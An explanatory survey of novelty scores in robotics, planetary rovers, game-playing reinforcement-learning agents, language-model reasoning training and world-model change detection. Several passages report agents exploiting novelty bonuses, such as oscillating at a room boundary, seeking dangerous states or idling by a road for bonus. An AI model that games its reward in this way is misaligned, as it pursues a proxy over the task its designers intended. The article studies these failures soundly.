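A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 images an hour, and a robot can rarely store, transmit or analyse them all. It can use a novelty score to choose which scenes to report, just as PHAD's score determined which packets a person should look at. It can also use the score to decide where to point its sensors or where to drive next. Some game-playing agents receive novelty as a reward.

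PHAD froze its record when training ended. A robot that did this would report the same unfamiliar doorway every time it drove past. To avoid that, it has to add new sights to its operating history as it goes. Its designers have to decide how quickly a sight becomes familiar and whether it can become novel again.

### Habituation as a novelty score

Habituation is the fading of a response to a stimulus that keeps recurring without consequences. It occurs in animals from sea slugs to humans. People who move next to a railway line, for example, soon stop noticing the trains. Habituation differs from fatigue in that a changed stimulus restores the response. The response also recovers if the original stimulus is absent for long enough.

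In *Detecting Novel Features of an Environment Using Habituation* (2000), Marsland, Nehmzow and Shapiro built habituation into a novelty filter for a mobile robot at the University of Manchester. The filter uses a self-organising map, a network that stores 100 typical sensor readings, or prototypes, in a 10-by-10 grid. For each new reading, it finds the closest prototype and moves that prototype and its eight neighbours in the grid a quarter of the way towards the reading.

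Each prototype also has a strength y, which starts at 1 and falls as the prototype is used. The rule comes from a 1976 model of habituation by James Stanley:

τ dy/dt = α(y₀ − y) − S

Here y₀ is the starting strength, and S is 1 while the prototype matches the incoming reading. The constant α governs recovery, and a smaller τ makes the strength change faster. Marsland and colleagues used α = 1.05, and τ = 3.33 for the closest prototype. With these values, the strength falls from 1 to 0.74 after one time step of matching, 0.24 after five and 0.09 after ten, and levels off at 0.048. The neighbours have a τ of 14.3, so their strength falls more slowly, to 0.71 after five steps.

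The novelty score of a reading is the strength of its closest prototype. The robot therefore stores its operating history as 100 prototypes, each with a strength, however far it has driven.

The score depends on how often the closest prototype has matched before, not on how well it matches the current reading. A reading unlike all 100 prototypes therefore scores near zero if the closest one has already habituated. Marsland and colleagues warned that a map of fixed size can fill up and then treat new things as familiar or lose old ones.

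They responded with a network that grows, published in 2002 as Grow When Required. It adds a prototype when the closest existing one matches the current reading poorly and has already matched many earlier readings. A prototype that has seldom matched may fit badly only because it is still adjusting, so the network trains it further before adding another. A new prototype starts halfway between the reading and the old closest match, at full strength. The history can then expand with the robot's surroundings, but a larger history uses more memory and takes longer to search.

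### What the robot found in the corridors

The corridor experiments used the fixed map of 100 prototypes. The robot followed the wall of a corridor for 10 metres. Every 10 centimetres, the filter received readings from the robot's 16 sonar sensors, which measure distance with sound. After each learning run, Marsland and colleagues repeated the route with learning switched off to see what still scored as novel. They subtracted the resting level of 0.048 from the scores, then added them up along the route.

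The total fell from 9.17 on the first learning run to 0.30 after three learning runs. The researchers then changed the surroundings in three ways, each time starting with the filter trained in the first corridor.

| Change | Total before learning there | After one learning run | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One door opened in the same corridor | 1.44 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| A second, similar corridor | 3.38 | 1.21 | 0.03 |
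| A wider corridor with glass and brick walls | 9.68 | 3.06 | 0.29 |

The totals are higher in places that look more different from where the filter learned. A filter that had learned in a large open area scored about 27 in each of the two new corridors. The scores were also high in sensible places. The main peak in the second corridor came at a doorway, which the researchers inspected and found to be set deeper into the wall than the doorways in the first corridor.

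Doorways took longer than walls to become familiar, because the robot passed them less often and sensed them from many angles. A thin crack in the wall scored as novel on the first and third runs but not on the second, because the sonar detected it only from certain positions. Marsland and colleagues kept the corridors static and set no alarm threshold, so they did not measure a false-alarm rate.

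In this version, prototypes that did not match a reading kept their strength. *A Real-Time Novelty Detector For A Mobile Robot*, by the same three researchers, adds forgetting. Without it, the filter would eventually learn to ignore an event that happened once a month. Prototypes outside the matching neighbourhood receive S = 0 and recover with τ = 100, which takes about 280 readings, or 28 metres of driving. The researchers opened a door and let the robot learn the changed corridor over three runs, closing the door for a test after each one. As the open door became familiar, the closed door, which the robot had known well, became steadily more novel.

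*Novelty Detection for Robot Neotaxis* describes the researchers' earlier test of forgetting on a much simpler robot, which had four light sensors and turned towards whichever light was most novel. When they switched off a steady light that the robot had habituated to, it turned back towards the dark spot if forgetting was on and did nothing otherwise. Each sensor had its own filter, so a familiar light could attract the robot again by shining on a different side. The researchers solved this by making the robot turn a full circle whenever it met something novel, so that all four filters learned it.

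### A visual memory for interesting scenes

Camera images are harder to compare than sixteen sonar distances because an image changes whenever the robot turns slightly. *Unsupervised Online Learning for Robotic Interestingness with Visual Memory* (2021) describes a system for finding "interesting" scenes in video, such as those worth exploring further or sharing with other robots. The system learns in three stages, none of which needs labels saying what is interesting.

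Long-term learning happens once, well before any mission. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct a large collection of general photographs. The system then keeps the compressing half of the network fixed and uses it to turn every camera frame into an embedding. Short-term learning adapts the system to a particular site. Operators show it images of ordinary scenes there, such as bare tunnel walls, so that it does not report them at the start of the mission. Online learning continues during the mission, as the system writes each new frame into its memory.

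The memory has a fixed number of slots, each the size of one embedding. To write a scene, the system updates every slot:

new slot = (1 − w) × old slot + w × scene

The shares w add up to 1, and the slots that most resemble the scene get the largest shares. A setting called the writing rate controls how unequal the shares are. At a high rate, nearly all of the scene goes into the most similar slot and replaces most of what was there, while at a low rate the scene spreads thinly over many slots.

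To read from memory, the system compares the scene with each slot and blends the slots, again giving the most similar ones the most weight. The blend is the closest thing to the scene that the memory can produce. The system then measures the cosine similarity between the blend and the scene, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they have nothing in common. The less similar they are, the higher the interest score.

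An example with a single memory slot shows how repetition lowers a scene's novelty score, defined here as one minus the cosine similarity between the scene and the slot. If the two are equally strong patterns with nothing in common, the first sighting scores 1. If each sighting replaces half of the slot's pattern with the scene's, the second sighting scores 0.29 and the third 0.05. If each replaces only a tenth, they score 0.89 and 0.77. The robot thus loses interest as a side effect of writing scenes to memory, whereas Marsland's filter tracks the loss of interest with a separate strength for each prototype.

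Each embedding is a grid of features that keeps the layout of the image, so the system can slide a stored scene across the new one and use the position where they match best. Suppose a stored row of features is 0 0 1 1 0 0 and the robot turns slightly, so that the same wall now gives 0 0 0 1 1 0. Compared position by position, the rows have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and the familiar wall looks half new. After a shift of one place, the similarity is 1. A Fourier transform gives the results for all shifts at once, which is faster than trying each one separately. The method does not compensate in the same way for changes of size, such as when the robot drives towards an object.

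The researchers tested the system on video from robots in underground tunnels, recorded for the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, and on drone footage. People had marked the interesting scenes. Because a robot must decide what is interesting during the mission, the researchers used the area under the curve of online precision, which measures whether the marked scenes rank near the top among the frames so far, without letting the system use later frames.

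In the tunnels, the system was on average 20% more accurate than the best earlier unsupervised methods. In robot exploration scenarios, it performed about as well as supervised methods, which learn from human-labelled examples.

### How fast to forget

Designers of both systems have to choose how quickly new observations replace old ones, and no single rate suits every kind of change. Suppose a robot patrols a tunnel and measures the ground height at two spots on each visit. It remembers one height for each spot, updates that height with the writing rule above, and flags any measurement that differs from it by more than 5 centimetres. At the first spot, a 20-centimetre rock falls and stays there. At the second, water rises by 1 centimetre per visit.

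With w = 0.5, the rock's score halves on each visit, from 20 to 10 to 5, so the robot flags it twice and then ignores it. But the remembered water level always stays less than 2 centimetres from the real one, so the tunnel could flood completely without the robot flagging it.

With w = 0.1, the robot flags the water on the seventh visit, when it has risen by 7 centimetres, but it also flags the rock on 14 visits in a row. A rate in between doesn't remove the conflict. The difference for the water approaches 1/w centimetres, so the robot can detect the rise only if w is below 0.2. At any such rate, it flags the rock at least seven times.

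The robot can keep two histories, one that updates quickly to detect sudden events and one that updates slowly or stays frozen to detect drift. Marsland and colleagues proposed something similar for inspection, in which the robot learns a model of a clean area that people have checked and then flags whatever is not in the model. The robot can also keep a list of flags that an operator has already dealt with, so that a slow history doesn't produce the same report again.

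How quickly a feature's novelty score recovers is a separate choice. Under the habituation rule with τ = 100, a fully habituated feature scores about 0.3 if it reappears after 30 readings and 0.95 if it reappears after 280. The right setting depends on how long something must be absent before its return is worth reporting. For a door that opens every morning, that time should be longer than a day.

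### Choosing what to look at in the sea and on Mars

*DINO-Explorer* (Jin, Lessa and colleagues, 2026), a recent underwater system, also involves a choice of forgetting rate. The study used 178 minutes of video that a remotely operated vehicle recorded during surveys of oyster restoration in the North Sea. The system turns each frame into an embedding, predicts the next embedding from the previous 50 and uses the prediction error as the score. This is surprise rather than novelty, as defined earlier, so a familiar fish that suddenly changes direction scores highly.

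The vehicle's own movement also changes the picture, so the system estimates how far the whole image has shifted and gives that estimate to the predictor. This cut false alarms by 45.5%. The system flags a peak in the score that exceeds the average of the last ten seconds by 2.5 standard deviations. If a cloud of silt thickens over several minutes, the average rises along with the score and the system may never flag it, as with the rising water in the tunnel.

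Fifteen people marked notable events without seeing the system's output, and the system caught 47.5% of the events they agreed on. Jin and colleagues emphasise a higher figure, 78.8%, which also counts events that reviewers confirmed only after the system had pointed them out. The system caught all of these added events by definition, and there were 148 of them for every 100 that the fifteen people had agreed on. The 47.5% figure is therefore the better guide to what the system misses.

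Judging by the blind figure, the prediction step added little, since comparing each embedding with the one before caught 48.2% of the same events. Prediction did better on the events that reviewers had confirmed from the system's own proposals. Sampling the video at regular intervals caught only 26.5% at about the same bandwidth, so choosing by content clearly helped.

All of this ran afterwards on a server, at 4.4 frames a second. In a real mission, the system would send video at the full 30 frames a second for three seconds either side of each flag and at one frame a second otherwise, which would save 48% of the bandwidth. The slower video would also help scientists estimate how common oysters were, which they could not do from the flagged clips alone. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, warns that maps built from selected observations are not unbiased estimates of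 the whole area.

NASA's AEGIS software lets Mars rovers choose their own targets. It finds rocks in a camera image, ranks them by properties such as size, brightness and shape rather than by novelty, and points an instrument at the best ones. This is useful after a drive, when a rover often has hours of power and daylight left before anyone on Earth has seen where it stopped. NASA JPL, which developed AEGIS, says it had selected 596 targets for the Curiosity rover and 293 for Perseverance by May 11, 2026. In its first year on Curiosity, AEGIS hit the kind of material scientists wanted more than 93% of the time, compared with about 24% expected from pointing blindly.

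Scientists set the ranking in advance, and the usual profile on Perseverance favours pale bedrock. The hundredth pale outcrop ranks as high as the first, which suits a survey that needs many comparable measurements. A dark rock would rank low, however unlike earlier rocks it was. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the software chose 56 of the 112 rocks that the instrument measured during one drive of 2.44 kilometres.

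*VAD4Space* (2026) provides a test for software that would pick out such a rock. Its Mars benchmark has 9,302 image tiles of typical terrain for training and 430 novel tiles for testing. The novel tiles fall into eight categories, including meteorites and mineral veins. Three of the others are drill holes, piles of dumped material and spots cleaned by the rover's dust removal tool. The rover made these features itself, so a detector could score well on them without finding anything of geological interest.

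## Game-playing agents rewarded for reaching rarely seen states

Designers of game-playing agents often add the novelty score to the reward that the agent learns to maximise, instead of using it to decide what to report. The agent is then rewarded for reaching unfamiliar parts of the game as well as for earning points. Every step earns a bonus, large or small, so there is no threshold. But because the agent learns to choose actions that raise the score, it will also learn to go wherever the score is wrongly high.

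### A game with few rewards

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. The player earns no points until they climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then a platform, climb down again, jump over an enemy and climb another ladder to reach a key.

Agents usually explore by taking a random action now and then and otherwise taking the best action they know. Until an agent has earned some points, it doesn't know which action is best, so it moves more or less at random. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues estimate that a random player finds the key once in a few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once in a few million.

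In small environments, designers can count how often the agent has visited each state and add a reward bonus proportional to 1/√N, where N is the count. They use the square root because the error in an average of N observations shrinks at that rate. In a video game, however, nearly every screen has a count of zero and gets the same bonus, so the bonus doesn't help the agent choose where to explore.

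### Turning probabilities into counts

The pseudo-counts of Bellemare and colleagues give the agent that direction. To derive one, let p be the probability that the density model gives a screen before seeing it once more, and q the probability it gives the same screen afterwards. A model that simply kept counts, and had seen the screen N times in n frames, would have

p = N/n and q = (N + 1)/(n + 1).

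The density model supplies p and q, so one can solve for N and n. The first equation gives n = N/p. Substituting this into the second gives q(N/p + 1) = N + 1, and therefore

N = p(1 − q)/(q − p).

Suppose p = 0.01 and q = 0.0108. Then N = 0.01 × 0.9892/0.0008, which is about 12, and n is about 1,240. The screen is therefore treated as having appeared about 12 times in 1,240 frames, even if this exact arrangement of pixels has never occurred before. If one sighting had doubled the probability to 0.02, N would be about 1.

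For small probabilities, N depends almost entirely on the relative rise from p to q, so a screen with a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ that rises by 8% also gets a pseudo-count of about 12. A cluttered screen can have a high surprisal however often the agent has seen it, because clutter is hard to predict pixel by pixel. The pseudo-count avoids this problem because it depends on how much one more sighting would lower the surprisal, which is 0.11 bits for an 8% rise.

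The formula requires a model that raises its probability for a screen after each sighting. If q equals p, N is infinite and the bonus vanishes, even for a new screen. If q is below p, N is negative and has no real square root. The size of the rise also matters. If the model discounts past screens at a fixed rate, as the robot's visual memory does, then q = (1 − w)p + w and the formula reduces to N = p(1 − w)/w. With w = 0.1, the pseudo-count cannot exceed 9, so the agent would still earn a noticeable bonus for a screen it had seen thousands of times.

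The density model that Bellemare and colleagues used shrinks each frame to 42 by 42 pixels in eight shades and predicts each pixel from up to four neighbours above it and to its left. They tested it on Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road, using a scripted player that alternated between long periods of waiting and walking. The pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in line with the number of crossings, although the cars were in different places each time. The pseudo-count was only a fraction of the true count, but the designer can compensate for this difference in scale by adjusting the size of the bonus.

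In the main experiment, the bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), where N is the screen's pseudo-count and the 0.01 prevents division by zero. The bonus is 0.5 for a pseudo-count of zero, 0.05 for a pseudo-count of 1, and 0.014 for a pseudo-count of 12.

After 50 million frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the bonus had visited 15 rooms and averaged 2,461 points. The same agent without it had visited two rooms. By 100 million frames, the average with the bonus was 3,439.

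The bonus was less helpful in games where points are easy to find. Bellemare and colleagues also trained a second learning algorithm with the bonus on 60 games. The agent did little better than random play in 10 of them, down from 15 without the bonus. But in Up 'n Down, a driving game, its average score fell from about 34,400 to 8,700.

### Counting shared features

A pseudo-count depends on which screens the density model treats as similar. Sasikumar (2017), in *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, argued that two screens should count as different only if they differ in features that matter to the task. In the game Q*bert, for example, the colours change at each new level but the task stays the same. An earlier agent with a novelty bonus did worse at Q*bert than one without, because the new colours made the whole second level look unfamiliar.

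Sasikumar's agent describes each screen by a list of features that are either present or absent, and uses the same list to estimate how many points it can expect. It estimates each feature's probability separately with the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule and multiplies these probabilities to get p. It then repeats the calculation after one more sighting of the screen to get q.

One of Sasikumar's examples has three features and a history of three identical screens, in which only the second feature is present. A feature absent from all three screens has a probability of 0.5/4, or 1/8, of appearing in the next one. The table extends the example to pseudo-counts, and in it 1 marks a feature that is present and 0 marks one that is absent.

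| Screen | p | q | Pseudo-count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 1 0 (seen three times) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 3.1 |
| 1 1 0 (never seen) | 0.096 | 0.243 | 0.49 |
| 1 0 1 (never seen) | 0.002 | 0.027 | 0.08 |

The familiar screen gets a pseudo-count close to its true count of three. The other two screens both have a true count of zero, but the one that shares two features with the history gets a pseudo-count six times the other's, so it earns a smaller bonus.

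For Atari games, the features were patches of colour and their relative positions, such as a green patch five tiles above a blue one. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent visited 14 rooms and averaged 2,745 points, compared with 400 for the same learning algorithm without the bonus. In Venture, another game with few rewards, it averaged 1,169 points, compared with zero without the bonus.

In Freeway, the bonus at first hurt performance. The moving cars kept producing new combinations of features, each of which earned a bonus, so the agent kept its chicken by the road and scored nothing, while the agent without a bonus averaged 29.9. When Sasikumar reduced the bonus by 30%, the chicken started crossing and the agent scored slightly higher than the one without a bonus.

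### Learning to imitate a random network

Burda and colleagues introduced random network distillation, which scores novelty using two neural networks rather than probabilities or counts. The target network has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The predictor network trains on the screens the agent sees and learns to produce the same numbers as the target. The novelty score is the squared difference between their outputs.

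The target's numbers have no useful meaning, but they are always the same for the same screen. The predictor's error is therefore small on screens like those it was trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The agent's operating history is whatever the predictor's weights retain from that training.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit. The predictor's error on new images of that other digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of it.

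If the predictor learned to copy the target perfectly, even unseen screens would score zero. The digit test suggests that ordinary training does not go that far, but the signal can still fade gradually. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists this fading as one of two serious drawbacks of the method. The other is that the results depend on how the designer sets the target's random weights. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistent bonuses with a target whose outputs are samples from a normal distribution.

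A designer also has to decide whether the agent's estimate of future novelty bonuses should stop when the game ends. If it did, the agent would be too reluctant to risk a jump towards an unseen room, because dying would forfeit any later bonuses. Burda and colleagues therefore let the estimate continue into the next game. They stopped the estimate of future points at the end of each game, because otherwise the agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die and repeat. The agent makes the two estimates separately and adds them.

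After almost 2 billion frames of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent averaged 8,152 points. An average human player scores 4,753, and the same learning algorithm without the novelty bonus scored 2,497. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. An agent rewarded only for novelty consistently found more than half of them. In some other games the bonus made little difference, and in Pitfall! the agent never found a positive reward with or without it.

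Burda and colleagues describe a limit on what the bonus achieved. The first level has six doors but only four keys, and to finish it the agent must save two keys for the last two doors. Opening the easier doors earns points immediately, and the novelty bonus was too small to make saving the keys worthwhile, so the agent saved them only by chance.

Once the agent had earned all the points it could reliably get, it also sought out dangerous situations, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these situations remained rare in its experience because they are hard to reach and survive. The same bonus might lead a physical robot to drive along the edge of a staircase.

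### The noisy television

An agent rewarded for novelty or for prediction error may stop exploring a maze if it finds a television there that shows an endless series of random images. No image ever repeats, so each has an exact count of zero. The agent also can't predict the next image, so its prediction error stays high. Habituation would help only if the filter matched all the images to the same prototype.

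*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested agents in a simulated maze with a television and gave them an action that changed the channel. The television slowed learning drastically, although with enough training some agents still reached the goal consistently.

The same problem arises without a television. Burda and colleagues tested a version of their agent that earned a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen. The game sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random, a standard setting that stops agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. The agent ended up moving back and forth across the boundary between two rooms because it could not predict whether its next step would take it across. It averaged 400 points, far fewer than the agent without a bonus.

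Random network distillation avoids this problem because the predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for the current screen, not predict the next one. But each random television image is still new to the predictor, so its error on these images falls only if what it learns from some of them carries over to others.

### Rewarding what the agent can learn

Some researchers tried to make the agent ignore anything it cannot influence by measuring prediction error only on features that help identify which action it took. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) notes that this fails if the agent has a television's remote control, because its actions change the picture and the television therefore counts as something it can influence.

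A 1991 proposal rewards the agent for a fall in its prediction error rather than for the error itself. The agent learns nothing from random images, so its error on them stays the same and earns no reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) develops a version of this for neural networks. One network predicts the next observation, and a second estimates how large the first one's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate minus the logarithm of the current error, so it is 0.69 if an update halves the error in a corridor and zero if the error on a television picture does not change.

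Hou and colleagues tested several bonuses on a simulated car. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 combinations and counted how many the agent visited. In a noisy version, the agent could also use a control that froze the car and returned random readings.

| What the bonus rewards | Visited without noise | Visited with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in prediction error | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
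| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Error in imitating a random network | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus expected noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error on features the agent influences | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Rewarding a fall in error gave the smallest drop, but two other bonuses in the table led to more exploration without noise. Its lead with noise is also uncertain, because the standard deviation over five runs was 14.6 percentage points, more than twice the gap to the next-best method. Hou and colleagues still describe the noisy television as an open problem.

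A closely related approach rewards Bayesian surprise, which measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. To see how this differs from surprisal, suppose the agent starts with no idea how biased a coin is, and then sees 500 heads and 500 tails. The surprisal of the next flip is 1 bit, just as it was for the first. But the first flip changed the agent's beliefs about the bias by 0.28 bits, while the next one changes them by less than 0.001 bits because the agent has almost nothing left to learn about the coin.

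Calculating that change for every weight in a neural network takes a lot of computation. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise* (Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues, 2022) instead measures how much the network's compact internal description of the next state changes after it receives the observation. In a simulation of a running robot with no random transitions, the agent covered about 73% of the possible states, compared with 26% for random network distillation. The paper also reports that the method still performed well when transitions were random.

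### Scoring the novelty of the surprise itself

Le, Do and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Surprise*, still used prediction errors but looked for repetition in them. A prediction error is usually a single number, the size of the difference between the prediction and the observation. They kept the whole list of differences and trained a second network to compress and reconstruct such lists. The reward is this network's reconstruction error, so if the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake, the network learns to reconstruct it and the reward falls, however large the mistake is. A short memory of mistakes from the current game lowers the reward for repeats the network hasn't yet had time to learn.

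Le and colleagues tested this in a maze where the agent could choose at any time to watch random images instead of looking for a red box. When random network distillation supplied the errors, adding the memory improved performance by about 25%. The agent reached an average reward of about 0.9, where 1 means it always found the box, but an agent with no bonus reached 0.85. Among the sample views the researchers examined, the random images still earned the largest bonus, so the memory reduced their attraction but did not remove it.

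The method made a larger difference in Montezuma's Revenge, where it averaged 5,187 points after 50 million frames, compared with 2,475 for random network distillation alone. Bellemare and colleagues reported 2,461 points for pseudo-counts after the same number of frames, almost matching random network distillation's score. Although the learning algorithms differed, the similar scores suggest that much of Burda and colleagues' 8,152 points came from training on about 40 times as many frames.

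In another test, the agent had to cross a grid without stepping into lava. It scored 78 out of 100 without a bonus but only 25 with random network distillation, because the rarely visited squares near the lava earned high bonuses. Adding the memory raised the score to 71, still below the score without a bonus.

### Training language models to reason

Language models trained to solve mathematical problems also receive few rewards. The model writes out a chain of reasoning, but a program checks only the final answer, so a model that never produces a correct solution has no reward to learn from. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), the chance of a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, a 20-step solution succeeds 12% of the time and a 50-step solution 0.5% of the time.

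Long chains of reasoning almost never repeat, so exact counts are as useless for them as for game screens. *CDE* (2025) describes an attempt to convert each chain into an embedding, sort the embeddings into cells and count the visits to each cell. The embeddings did not distinguish well enough between different ways of reasoning.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) computes a novelty bonus from the model's own internal activations, which avoids training the extra networks that random network distillation requires. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) adopts this bonus as an optional addition with a weight of 0.1. The bonus is larger for an answer whose activations point in a direction that other answers to the same question do not share. If three answers point in one direction and a fourth points in a perpendicular one, the fourth gets about three times the bonus of each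 of the others, because in this simple case the bonus is roughly one divided by the number of answers in that direction. The history is only the current batch of answers, so an answer can earn the bonus again in a later batch.

Pseudo-counts have also returned in programs that search a tree of possible reasoning steps. These programs usually give a larger bonus to branches they have visited less often. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (2026) replaces the visit count with a pseudo-count that a small added component estimates from the model's activations. A branch then gets a smaller bonus if its reasoning resembles steps already explored elsewhere in the search. The estimate covers only text the model wrote itself, so unpredictable tool output does not directly add to the bonus.

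Rewarding novelty is riskier here than in a game, because many new answers would be wrong. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) therefore gives the bonus only for correct answers and limits it to 20% of the maximum ordinary reward.

A novelty bonus can also damage abilities that the training does not test. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added random network distillation directly to the reward while training a model on mathematics. The model became worse at things it could do before, because a reward for correct mathematics does not preserve other skills. The proposed remedy is to train two copies of the model. The first, the explorer, receives the novelty bonus. The second learns from a varied selection of the explorer's successful solutions and then trains with a reward for correct answers only.

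A model can also explore without a bonus by reading its earlier attempts before it tries again. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026) reports that this raised the share of problems solved over repeated attempts by an average of 4.88 percentage points compared with random sampling. The method also matched the final result of random sampling with a quarter as many calls to the program that checks the answers. The model then learns to reproduce the successful solutions without access to its earlier attempts.

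## Agents that notice when their world has changed

Game-playing agents usually stop learning before people put them to use, so they depend on the world staying as it was during training. Suppose an agent has learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk through it to a goal. If the door then jams, the agent may keep turning the key indefinitely. A count of past screens would not reveal the change, because the agent has seen the key and the closed door thousands of times and only the result of turning the key is different.

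An agent can detect that its world has changed if it has a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the next observation from past observations and actions. Many agents already have one, because practising inside it reduces the number of steps they need in the real environment. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, reused the world model as a detector. They define novelty as a sudden, lasting change in how the world looks or behaves that nobody anticipated during training. They detect such a change with a score that measures surprise.

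### From an imagined state to a score

Most of the tests used DreamerV2, an agent that summarises everything it has seen and done as a list of numbers, called its history. At each step it also estimates the current state of the world as a set of probabilities for 32 hidden variables, each with 32 possible values.

DreamerV2 makes this estimate twice, once from the history alone and once after it has also seen the new image. The first is the state it imagined and the second is the state it observed. The novelty score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same states z, this is

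D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log(P(z)/Q(z)).

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and it grows as Q assigns less probability to states that are likely under P. Mazzaglia and colleagues used a similar quantity as a reward for exploration, but here a high score is a reason for the agent to stop.

The designer would normally choose a threshold for the score, but Zollicoffer and colleagues object that tuning one requires some idea of the changes to come. For a simpler score they also tested, the tuned threshold ranged from 0.5 in one Atari game to 7 for a simulated walker. Their objection is weaker if the threshold is calibrated on data from normal operation, because this requires no examples of changes. They did not compare their method with the same score using a threshold calibrated this way.

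### Replacing the threshold with a second divergence

Their alternative compares the score with another quantity computed from the same image. It uses four estimates of the current state:

- P uses both the history and the image.
- P_h uses only the history.
- P_x uses only the image.
- P_0 uses neither.

The agent obtains P_x and P_0 by giving the model an empty history. It treats the image as ordinary as long as

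D(P‖P_h) ≤ D(P‖P_0) − D(P‖P_x).

The left side is the novelty score, which training pushes towards zero. On the right, D(P‖P_0) measures how far the full estimate is from a guess made with no information, and D(P‖P_x) measures how much of that distance remains when the model has the image but no history. Their difference is what the image contributes on its own.

Zollicoffer and colleagues start from cross-entropy, the average surprisal of one set of probabilities when the true states follow another. They take the cross-entropy of P_0 relative to P and subtract that of P_x. Each cross-entropy equals a divergence plus the entropy of P, so the entropy cancels and leaves the right side of the bound. Writing out the logarithms makes the comparison easier to interpret:

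average of log(P/P_h) ≤ average of log(P_x/P_0),

with both averages taken over P. The left side is the information the image adds when the agent knows the history, and the right side is what it adds when the agent doesn't. In a familiar world, the history already predicts most of what the image will show, so the left side is small. The agent flags an image that adds more information with the history than without it, which suggests that the history was misleading.

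Suppose the door can only be open or shut, and the image always shows which. With no history, the model gives each state a probability of 50%, so the right side is 1 bit. With a history that includes the agent turning the key, the model gives "open" a probability of 98%. If the door opens, the left side is 0.03 bits and the agent carries on. If the door stays shut, the left side is 5.6 bits and the agent flags the image.

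The right side can also be negative if the image without the history gives a worse estimate than no information at all. A divergence cannot be negative, so in that case the agent flags the image whatever its score.

Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the bound as a useful approximation and not a strict guarantee. Their argument assumes that the model is correct and that training has reduced the left side to zero. Even then, the bound holds only if the image is informative on average. The designer also has no setting that trades more false alarms for faster detection.

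### Broken doors, frozen cars and longer legs

The researchers tested agents in three sets of simulations and did not retrain them after changing the simulations. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, they jammed the door, removed it, reversed the agent's controls or moved the agent at random. In four Atari games, they made cars invisible or froze them, disabled a boxer's arm and strengthened gravity. In DeepMind Control, a set of simulated bodies, they lengthened limbs, added noise to the images and changed friction or joint damping.

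The researchers compared the bound with two other methods. PP-Mare, which they built, turns the imagined and observed states back into images and averages the difference between their pixels. RIQN, published in 2021, uses five models to predict each feature of the next observation and accumulates the errors over time. Both methods have parameters that must be set by hand, which the researchers tuned for each environment.

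The bound had a false-alarm rate of at most 1% in every environment. PP-Mare reached 4% in one Atari game and 3% in MiniGrid. RIQN's rate was between 17% and 43% in the Atari games, 52% in MiniGrid and as high as 68% in DeepMind Control. The bound also ran about 500 times as fast as RIQN on Atari and 1,300 times as fast on DeepMind Control.

Detection delay is the number of steps between when a change first becomes observable and when the agent flags it. The table gives average delays for some of the changes.

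| Change | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid: controls reversed | under 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Freeway: cars freeze | under 0.01 | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| Kangaroo: player moved to another floor | 9.9 | 85.2 | 166.3 |
| Boxing: one arm disabled | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| Walker: slightly longer thighs | under 0.01 | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Cart and pole: heavier pole | 51.9 | 45.4 | 6.2 |
| Quadruped: strongly damped joints | 112.9 | 52.9 | 103.0 |

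On Atari, the bound was the fastest to detect 10 of the 12 changes. On DeepMind Control, it was fastest or tied on only 8 of 24, and the other two methods were fastest on the rest. RIQN's delays there are short partly because of its false alarms, since a detector that flags many ordinary steps will soon flag a changed one by chance.

The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen novel step scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The KL score had the highest AUC for 16 of the 24 DeepMind Control changes, but for the quadruped's damped joints its AUC was 0.51, hardly better than guessing. Damping changes how a body moves but not how it looks, and its effect on any one step may be too small to stand out.

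### Familiar objects that behave differently

Counting observations would not detect several of these changes. When the controls are reversed, every screen the agent sees can be one it has seen before, but each action leads to the wrong screen. A frozen car looks like a moving one in any single frame. In *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022) changed a physical property of the stone blocks in Angry Birds, a game in which the player launches birds to knock down structures, so an identical shot moved the blocks differently.

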